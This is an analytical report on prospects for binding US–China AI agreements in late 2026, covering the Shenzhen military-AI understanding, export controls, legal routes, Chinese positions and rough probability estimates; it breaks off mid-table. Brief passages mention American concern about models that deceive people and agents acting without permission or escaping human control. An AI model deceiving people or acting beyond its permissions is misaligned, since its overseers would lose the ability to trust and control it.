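The Chinese state news agency Xinhua covered the same speech in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026). It gave the dialogue one sentence, on guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings, and did not mention model testing, human judgement or the channel. The omission may mean little in a short report on a dinner, but it leaves Bessent as the only source for the plan to exchange testing methods.

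### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The understanding on humans in military decisions appears in no written statement, and the main evidence for it is what Bessent told CNBC the next day. One participant's spoken account is weak evidence of what both sides accepted, and the Chinese account adds little support.

Xinhua reported that the leaders had agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive, strategically stable relationship", according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). On AI, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports this call in the same wording and does not mention military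 use. *Доналд Тръмп*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, adds that Trump wanted wider cooperation on AI, farm goods and energy.

Xi's remark about human control does not confirm what Bessent described. Xi had used nearly the same words about AI development in general at the White House in September, as Roytburg recorded, so the phrase would have appeared in the Chinese account whether or not the two men discussed weapons. They may have reached an oral understanding that Beijing preferred to keep out of its record, or Bessent may have given a military meaning to a broad statement.

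Bessent's own descriptions also differ. According to The Straits Times, he said in the CNBC interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target. The last covers only the start of a large operation, which a human commander orders in any case, so neither military would have to change anything it does now.

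"Involved" is just as loose, since it covers an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the understanding, warned in VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions must stay in human hands. He also said that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war are still lacking. Without a definition of which decisions are reserved for humans, an observer could not say what would violate the understanding, and neither government has offered the other a way to check for violations.

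The Lima affirmation is stronger than the Shenzhen understanding in every respect except scope. It is in writing and specifies one decision, while the Shenzhen understanding covers much more military activity.

### The November round and the Miami summit

Washington and Beijing confirmed 27 November as the date of their next AI dialogue, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It reported that their teams had been working out the agenda, participants and topics, both online and in person, within the trade consultation mechanism. On 24 November Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. Both reports came out before the 27th, so they are good evidence that the meeting was planned but don't show whether it took place.

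The Chinese side had ideas for the November round that went beyond the September texts. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported them in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* after speaking to people close to the Chinese negotiators. Time had been short in September, so the two governments planned to move on to specific problems in November. The account suggested that they start with a shared classification of AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. It also wanted other countries to have more of a voice.

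Its proposal for the incident channel is the most relevant to binding talks. The account argued that the arrangement must not remain a verbal promise, and that the two sides should fix which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. An agreed consequence for failing to report would bring the channel closer to an obligation than anything either government has announced. However, a state-linked account can be used to test an idea without committing the Chinese government. The two sides could also put all these rules into a document without legal force.

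A fourth Trump–Xi meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Any AI text the presidents endorse there would most likely have to come from the November round or the action plan they ordered in Shenzhen. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue is held within the trade consultations, so it could also end if the truce collapses.

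## Would Washington enter binding AI talks with Beijing?

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of AI in any form. The next day he announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails". The two statements are consistent if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents, and most of the evidence supports that reading. But his administration has put far more work into keeping advanced chips from China than into preparing a negotiation. It might accept a legal duty to warn Beijing about AI incidents, but it would almost certainly refuse binding limits on what American companies build.

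### Global rules and the American lead

The administration has rejected global rules for AI since Trump returned to office. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States refused to sign a joint statement that China signed. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. He said much the same at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. When Xi promoted a world AI organisation in late 2025, Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) contrasted his campaign with the US refusals. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reported.

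These refusals concern the UN and other multilateral forums. Bessent was offering China the incident channel in the same week as the "globalist scheme" speech. Even in the Shenzhen speech, Trump acknowledged that AI, though "almost completely good", had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

His other objection applies to Beijing as much as to the UN. In a CBS interview before the trip, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, but he rejected any regulation that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Bessent similarly told CNBC that Chinese models were dangerous and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed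 AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

In principle, a country that is ahead might welcome a binding limit, because a freeze would preserve its lead. But unless it can tell whether its rival has stopped too, it risks complying while the rival catches up. A president who believes that "whoever wins SI wins" has little reason to take that risk.

Trump has also preferred voluntary promises to law at home. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, Trump described it as an accord to "self-police", and it has no legal force. This weakens Washington's negotiating position, because a government that can't legally make its laboratories stop a training run can't credibly promise Beijing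 that they will. Any treaty limiting the laboratories would therefore need a domestic law too.

### The chip rule of 16 November

The administration's most concrete recent act on AI and China is a unilateral restriction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes American export rules, filed a new rule on 16 November. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

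Earlier rules limited shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold applies to the combined power of linked data centres, which makes it harder to avoid by splitting work among small sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced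 chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" in response, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

Until US officials offer to relax the new rule in return for something from Beijing, it is better evidence that Washington prefers to slow China by itself than that it wants limits on both countries. The BIS (2026) announcement gives the rule's purpose only as stopping companies from getting round existing restrictions. Bessent has presented the curbs as permanent good policy, and neither he nor the announcement names anything Beijing could do to have them relaxed. The rule could still be used in a bargain. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main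 requests in September, so it gives Washington more to trade, and as an interim rule open for comment until 19 January 2027, it is fairly easy to change.

One part of the rule could unintentionally help a future negotiation. It requires chip suppliers to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership. Such records would help verify a limit on large training runs, though they would reveal little about data centres inside China.

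### What Trump said after Shenzhen

The best evidence of willingness is two remarks Trump made within about a day of leaving China. At the White House on 20 November, he said AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi, "the two of us", would do some joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. According to Frudd, he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He added the condition that regulation must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

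This was a real change of tone. On the morning of the September summit, Trump had posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). By November his party had lost both chambers of Congress, voters from both parties had turned against unlimited building of data centres, and a run of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. These domestic pressures could outlast the goodwill from a summit.

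But "guardrails" could refer to the incident channel the two governments had already promised, the spoken understanding on military AI, or something they have yet to discuss, and none of these would need a legal text. Trump's condition about trillions of dollars also rules out the measures that would cost companies most, which are the ones a government would most want to make binding on its rival. His remarks therefore raise the odds of another political commitment much more than the odds of a treaty.

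### Laboratories and Congress

The companies that a treaty would restrain are less opposed to restraint than they were. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Amodei then proposed steps to the UN Security Council that resemble a negotiating agenda. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

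AI companies are divided, though. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people might lose control of far more capable systems, and said researchers would have to leave their "default path", as VOA reported. Roytburg also points out that a few rich companies could most easily meet testing and verification rules, which gives Anthropic and OpenAI a commercial reason to favor such rules.

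The laboratories' support removes one argument against talks, that American industry would fight any limit, but it doesn't give Washington a mandate to negotiate. The White House answered the calls for a slowdown with a voluntary accord, and Trump had told Nvidia's Jensen Huang in September that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax".

Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June meant to preserve human judgement in military uses of AI, but neither has passed. These are proposals for American law, and a binding agreement with China would also need members who accept Beijing as a partner. Many of the same Democrats want to be tougher on China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press the administration to enforce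 or reinstate strict controls on high-end chips after the new Congress takes office in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Lawmakers were also close to a deal to ban Chinese cars.

A domestic pause could still make Washington more willing to negotiate. If American companies faced legal limits, they and their representatives would have a strong interest in making Chinese companies face the same ones, and only an agreement with Beijing could do that. But Congress would first have to enact the pause, probably over Trump's veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses.

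### Treasury, Commerce and the Pentagon

Bessent, who runs the AI dialogue with China, also leads the push for tighter chip controls. On 13 November he publicly criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department over Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence of this. Bessent said the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on an export control list for months, but Commerce "has the pen" (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

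Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that Bessent confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room, though Commerce denies that the conversation took place. They reviewed official notices and found that Commerce had not added any companies to its export restriction list in more than a year. Their sources said Lutnick feared that doing so would escalate the trade war. The Washington Post reported that Trump had asked Lutnick three times to pursue more chip restrictions and that Lutnick pushed back each time.

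Neither Trump, Lutnick nor Bessent has publicly asked China for a binding commitment on AI. Lutnick wants to sell China chips and keep the peace on trade. Bessent wants tight control of the best chips, more balanced trade, and enough contact to avoid an accident. Trump wants the US to lead in AI and a good relationship with Xi. He described his two secretaries as one who wanted to be friendly with China and one who wanted "a blowup", and said he understood both sides. His instructions have left room for disagreement. Bessent said on 13 November that China should get nothing above Nvidia's H100, but a week later he told CNBC that the newer H200 was still available under licence, according to The Straits Times.

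The split makes it harder to agree on a negotiating mandate, but it wouldn't stop a determined president. In its press release, BIS described the chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for a department to use about its own rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads it as a sign of the split. The White House got its rule despite Commerce, and could presumably get a mandate the same way if Trump cared as much about one.

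The Pentagon sounds more open. Elbridge Colby, its top policy official, said in early December that Washington might "make a deal of some kind" with China. The two militaries have been trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, but differing views inside the administration have slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If officials struggle to agree among themselves on a modest memorandum, they would find an AI treaty even harder.

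Decisions about staff and organisation show the same priorities. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. By contrast, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The administration has not announced an AI negotiating team, a chief negotiator or a budget for verification. Some of that work could be secret, but verification would probably need money from Congress, which is hard to hide completely.

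### Three legal routes

Under American law, a president can make a binding agreement with another country in three ways. All three bind the United States equally in international law, but they differ in who has to approve them, what they can cover and how long they are likely to last.

A treaty takes the longest. Negotiators sign a text, the president sends it to the Senate, and the Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings and may propose conditions. Two-thirds of the senators present (67 if all 100 vote) must consent before the president can ratify it. Limits on private companies usually require a further law. The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to American industry until October 1998.

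The second route replaces the two-thirds vote with ordinary legislation. Both houses pass it by majority, although the filibuster usually means it needs 60 votes in the Senate. Richard Nixon used this route in 1972 for the interim agreement that limited American and Soviet missiles. The same bill can contain the rules for companies, so this route would be more practical for an AI agreement that restrains laboratories. A president can't easily leave Congress out of military limits either, because a federal statute requires a treaty or further legislation for any agreement that limits American armaments "in a militarily significant manner".

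The president, or an official he authorises, can make an executive agreement without a vote in Congress. The State Department approves the negotiation and later reports the text to Congress. The president can promise only what the Constitution or existing law already lets him do. He can agree to send warnings to Beijing, keep a human in command of nuclear weapons, or loosen export rules that his own officials wrote. The agreement would not by itself let him order a company to stop training a model.

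Trump's power to make companies report incidents is less clear. Washington would need those reports to warn Beijing reliably. Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War industrial law, to demand safety information from developers, but Trump revoked that order. WilmerHale raises a similar doubt about the legal authority for the chip rule. BIS had supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and then acted without the bill.

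| Route | Approval needed | Prospects in 2027 and 2028 | Under the next president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Poor, and probably too slow for this term | Can probably withdraw after giving notice; any law for companies stays until Congress repeals it |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate | Possible if Trump asks for it and Democrats agree | Much the same as a treaty |
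| Executive agreement | The president alone | Realistic for narrow duties | The easiest to end |

The midterms slightly improve the poor odds of the first two routes. Democrats who want limits on AI will control both chambers, and Republicans are more likely to support an agreement with China from Trump than from a Democrat. But neither party will have the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty, and Democrats preparing to investigate the administration's chip sales will be wary of giving it a success with Beijing. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Time is also short. The 2010 New START treaty with Russia took about a year to negotiate and eight more months to pass the Senate, even though its negotiators could build on decades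 of earlier treaties. Only an executive agreement is realistic before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless a serious accident changes what Congress will accept.

Senate consent also gives a treaty less protection than the difficulty of winning it suggests. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, each after six months' notice and without a Senate vote. A modest executive agreement, by contrast, can last. The American and Chinese defence ministries signed one on military safety at sea in 1998, and its working group met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026. The agreement has survived five changes of president, probably because it requires the two sides to do little more than meet and talk. A deal that loosened chip controls would be far more vulnerable, since the next president could tighten them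 again by rewriting the rule. The November rule cancelled a chip regulation that Biden had issued in January 2025 and that nobody had enforced.

### Which topics Washington might accept

Washington's willingness to enter binding talks varies too much by topic for a single answer. The percentages in this section are rough judgements of the chance that it would give negotiators a mandate for a binding text within the next year if Beijing were ready to do the same. No survey or prediction market supports them.

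Binding talks on **incident warnings** are the most promising, with perhaps a 10 to 20% chance. Washington proposed the idea, Trump could approve it alone, and it would require little of American companies beyond reporting. The main obstacle is that a memorandum without legal force could give officials most of the benefit and be quicker to write.

The chance that Washington would enter binding talks on AI in nuclear command seems to be about 10%. The United States has already publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, so it would give up nothing by making that promise legally binding. But because the promise already exists, few officials have a reason to spend months negotiating a binding version.

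On **biological misuse**, Trump has supported at least one international check. In September 2025 he told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Washington could easily sign a ban on helping terrorists. A duty to test models for dangerous biological knowledge and show Beijing the results would be much harder to accept, because American agencies would have to reveal what they know about biological weapons. A reasonable estimate is about a 5% chance that Washington would enter binding talks on anything beyond a general ban.

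On military AI more broadly, the chance that Washington enters binding talks is below 5%. The Shenzhen understanding was only spoken, the Pentagon is building a command for autonomous warfare, and the United States voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025. A limit with real military effect would also have to go through Congress.

Testing before release suits exchange better than a treaty, as Bessent's plan implies. Washington has no law requiring such tests, and it would be odd to accept a duty to Beijing that it has not imposed on its own companies.

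**Limits on training** are the least likely, at 1 or 2%. They conflict with Trump's wish to win, Bessent's view that American models are the best defence against Chinese ones, and the condition about trillions of dollars. They also need legislation and inspections that nobody in the administration has begun to prepare. Amodei, Altman and Ansari might change that over several years, most likely by first persuading Congress to limit American companies.

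## Would Beijing enter binding AI talks with Washington?

Beijing might agree to a legal duty to report AI incidents to Washington, but it would almost certainly refuse to let Americans inspect Chinese models. Since 2023 it has proposed a series of plans for governing AI internationally. These are mostly for the United Nations or large groups of countries, and little in them would limit what a Chinese laboratory may build. The plans still make China look readier than the United States to accept binding rules, as does its power to order its AI companies to do things that Washington can only ask of its own.

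### China's proposals since 2023

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. He asked governments to keep AI under human control and be careful with its military uses, and he supported UN talks about an international body to govern it. He also objected to countries using their technological dominance to hold back AI elsewhere, a plain reference to American chip controls. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, reads more like a development programme. The passages in *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, from Digital Watch, cover clean power, data centres, common standards for computing power and help for developing countries.

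In July 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also signed a legal text on AI, an agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed as founding members, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

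China's Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, and states normally create such bodies by treaty. So Beijing has no objection in principle to binding texts about AI. But the ministry's summaries describe cooperation, training and aligned standards, and mention no limit on any member's systems. None of the founders the ministry named competes with China at the frontier. Beijing gave up very little by signing, so WAICO is weak evidence that China would accept restraint.

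Xi's calls for human control have the same weakness. He has repeated them for three years, most recently to Trump in Shenzhen, so they are a settled position. But he has not publicly said who would check that a country keeps its AI under control, or what should happen if it doesn't. He was much more specific about aid at the Shanghai conference in July, where he promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 of them.

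### The UN as "main channel"

On 28 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue with Washington, which seemed closer to the American model, marked a shift in China's position and whether it could be a sufficient framework for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Guo answered that the UN should be the "main channel". He called the dialogue an "important pathway towards AI for good and for all", as translated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

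People who quote the "important pathway" remark as a sign of willingness usually leave out the question Guo was answering. He could have said that the dialogue was enough, or that it might produce rules, but he said neither. He also described it as part of a stable relationship between the two countries, which seems to be how Beijing treated the Geneva talks as well.

On 23 October, Wang Yi told John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This comes closer to joint rule-making than anything in the September summit texts, and Wang is senior enough for the wording to matter. But he was speaking to two private Americans, and countries can discuss rules for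 years without negotiating any.

Beijing has a political reason to keep the UN first. It presents itself as a voice for developing countries, and a deal between two superpowers would undercut that. In June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries" (Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has sat in on unofficial US–China dialogues, reports that some Chinese analysts worry a quick bilateral framework would look like a "G2".

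Beijing's preference for the UN does not completely rule out a bilateral text. The UN may appeal to Beijing partly because it can safely ask for binding rules there, since Washington rejects UN control of AI and nothing will come of the request. But some Chinese specialists see a way to combine bilateral and UN talks. Writers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argued in May 2026 that only China and the United States could drive the world towards an effective framework. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the bilateral understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then to the UN. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises both views. A US–China agreement that other states could join later would answer much of the G2 objection.

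### Binding rules at home

China has regulated AI by law for longer than the United States has. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content and data. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. Later rules cover chatbots that imitate people and the labelling of AI-generated content.

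For a treaty, this matters mostly because it gives Beijing the capacity to comply. If Beijing promised that its developers would report incidents, it could make them do so. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours, which is close to the domestic system that specialists think an incident channel needs. Ratification would not be an obstacle either, because the legislature's Standing Committee does not defy the leadership.

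China's domestic AI rules are limited evidence that Beijing is willing to enter binding talks. They don't cover models that a company builds but does not offer to the public, and American specialists most fear a loss of control at that stage. Beijing can also change its own rules next year, and a treaty would take away some of that power.

According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts ask why Americans lead the conversation on AI safety when the United States has no basic federal framework, and argue that it should settle its domestic rules first. American experts point to California's law on frontier AI and to existing consumer protection rules. The Chinese argument gives Beijing a respectable reason to wait, and Washington will find it hard to answer while it relies on voluntary accords.

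### What "safety" and "controllable" mean

Xi wants AI to be "secure and controllable". The usual Chinese phrase, *anquan kekong*, covers more than AI that obeys its operators and doesn't hurt anyone, which is how an American will probably read the English. *Anquan* means both safety and security, so it can apply to a model that gives dangerous advice, a hacker, a foreign spy or a political rumour. *Kekong*, "controllable", can mean that humans control the machine, but in Chinese technology policy it often means that China controls the supply, so that no foreign government can cut it off. Kimmel warns that the same words can stand for protecting users or for protecting home-grown technology against foreign threats.

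In the unofficial dialogues recounted first-hand in Geopolitechs, Chinese participants were thinking mainly about chip restrictions, model filing, content rules and copyright. The Americans wanted to talk about models that deceive people, agents that act without permission, and setting up warning systems before a catastrophe.

Beijing does show concern about catastrophic risk. The think tank essay from May listed loss of control as a danger that could spread across nuclear, biological and financial systems, and Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". But the two sides' ideas of risk overlap only in part.

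Vague terms would cause trouble in a binding agreement, though they do little harm in a summit statement, which each government can interpret in its own way. If the two governments promised to report any "serious AI safety incident", Chinese officials could include a chatbot that spreads banned political material, which Americans would not consider an incident. Negotiators would do better to require reports of events that both sides can observe, such as an AI agent entering a foreign network without permission. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has already suggested a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, which would be a sensible place to start.

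Americans also stretch the word "security", which Washington uses to justify chip controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Xi complained in July about the "overstretching" of national security. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University similarly warned against turning AI security into an "all-purpose justification" for restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange.

### Slowing down, and the fear of containment

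When Amodei published his September essay calling for AI companies to slow down, Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented his remark as an answer to the calls for a slowdown. On that reading, Beijing has rejected a slowdown outright.

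In the same essay, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and urged Washington to keep its restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Guo was therefore responding to a proposal to slow everyone down while keeping China behind, which the state-run Global Times called a "Cold War playbook" for AI. He asked for "open and inclusive development" and did not endorse slowing down in any form. But his answer is poor evidence of what Beijing would say to an equal limit on both countries, because nobody had offered one.

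Chinese officials have grounds to suspect that American proposals on AI safety are linked to containment. Amodei wants both pacing and an American lead, and Bessent wants the lead too. China Daily complained on 12 November that the United States was promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips abroad. The suspicion is also convenient because it lets Beijing turn down a proposal without discussing its merits.

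Chinese scholars' statements about what they would accept are a better guide. Xiao thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and favours narrow subjects on which both sides clearly share a risk. Cai would accept an exchange of methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but only if both sides contribute. She thinks China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that Washington defines alone. Sun told AFP, in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, that he would rather keep chip exports out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere. None of the three speaks for the government, but they all leave room for small, reciprocal agreements and not for limits written by Washington.

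Many Chinese observers also fear that Congress or a new president could undo an agreement, Geopolitechs reports, and that anything China had disclosed under it would then be used as evidence of Chinese bad faith. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal is a recent example of such a reversal. Legal force is part of what makes a binding agreement attractive to a government with this worry, but it gives limited reassurance if the president can withdraw with six months' notice.

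### Negotiating from behind

Critics of China's record on arms control expect it to refuse limits on AI until it has caught up. According to Kimmel, Beijing appears to be "racing for nuclear parity" instead of negotiating while it is behind, and he considers this a better guide to AI than past arms treaties.

A country that accepts an arms freeze while it is weaker makes its weakness permanent. It also has more to lose from inspection, because a small nuclear force survives partly by being hard to find. So it builds first and negotiates once it has as much to trade as its rival. Beijing has refused repeated American requests to join nuclear arms talks. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and would pass 1,000 by 2030, while the United States has about 3,700 in its military stockpile.

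Chinese officials deny that they want parity. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the State Council wrote that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and does not take part in arms races, and that the countries with the largest arsenals have the main duty to disarm. In August 2025 Guo called it neither reasonable nor realistic to ask China to join talks with Washington and Moscow. Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, was blunter in July 2020. He said that China would gladly take part the next day if the Americans came down to its level, which would have required them to scrap about nine-tenths of their warheads.

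The warhead numbers don't show which side is right about the motive, because a thousand warheads would still leave China well short of the American total, and Beijing has never said how many its "minimum" allows. The motive may not matter much for AI. Fu offered to join only if the numbers were equal, so both the official Chinese position and the critics' theory imply that Beijing will stay out of limits while it is far behind.

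The gap between China and the United States is much smaller in AI than in nuclear weapons. Estimates that Geopolitechs collected in the spring of 2026 put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones (Epoch AI, a research group) or six to twelve months behind (Amodei), and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind (the US government's testing centre). If Beijing is waiting to catch up before it negotiates, it may not have to wait decades. But warhead counts are fairly stable, while the gap in AI can close or reopen with one new model, so Beijing might never feel sure that it had caught up.

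A ceiling on model size could even suit China, which is behind. If both governments agreed that nobody would train a model larger than today's largest, American laboratories would reach the limit first and Chinese ones would have time to catch up. Beijing might therefore object less to the ceiling than to the inspections used to enforce it.

Inspection is harder to accept for AI than for missiles, because an inspector could copy a model. White-box inspection, which examines how a model works internally, would mean opening its weights, its code and perhaps its training data. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts worry that joint testing could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies, and a demand for white-box inspection would probably cross a red line. They also recognise that promises are hard to verify through external testing alone. American laboratories would have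 much the same concerns about Chinese inspectors, so this obstacle would probably remain even if China caught up.

Some Chinese observers accuse Washington of the same habit in reverse. According to Geopolitechs, they argue that the United States seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. If they and the American critics are both right, the two governments should be most willing to negotiate when their best models are about equal. Geopolitechs partly attributes Washington's return to the subject in 2026 to the shrinking gap. But near-equality could just as easily make each side race harder, and one revival of talks isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

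### Suspended talks and unanswered calls

Even if Beijing signed a binding agreement on AI incidents, Washington would want to know whether Chinese officials would answer the phone during a crisis, and China's record on this is poor.

In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact with Washington, including climate talks, cooperation against drugs and crime, and three military channels. One of those channels was a series of meetings held under a 1998 agreement on military safety at sea. Despite the agreement, the meetings did not resume until April 2024.

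In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for such moments. The Chinese side did not connect the call, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry put off further talks on nuclear arms control after a single round, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

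American officials tend to think a crisis line should stay open however bad relations are. Beijing has treated contact as something the other side earns, and has withheld it to show anger. An AI channel would therefore be most likely to fail when the two governments needed it most, for example if an unexplained cyberattack hit a Chinese port during a standoff over Taiwan.

However, Beijing usually resumes cooperation it has suspended. In Shenzhen, Xi praised the two countries' cooperation on drugs, the return of illegal migrants and online fraud, according to Global Times (2026). His government had suspended some of that work in 2022.

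Beijing also kept meeting with Washington in 2026 despite several disputes. In July, Trump released intelligence that he said showed Chinese interference in American elections. Lin Jian called it a smear, but when a reporter asked whether it might affect Xi's visit to the United States, he made no threat, and Xi went in September. Beijing opposed the November chip rule, but Xi still met Trump. Officials from both countries then held farm trade talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). However, none of these disputes was about Taiwan, the issue behind the suspensions of 2022 and 2024.

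A binding agreement would make Beijing less likely to go silent, but judging by the maritime meetings, only slightly. It would be more effective to separate the duty to warn from everything that Beijing tends to cancel. If a technical office had to send a short notice within a day, stopping those notices would be a weaker public gesture than cancelling a minister's phone call or a delegation's visit. The United States is not perfectly reliable either, since the Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed.

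### Which topics Beijing might accept

The estimates below are rough judgements, made on the same terms as those for Washington.

| Topic | Chance | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | 15–25% | A text without legal force would be quicker and easier to suspend |
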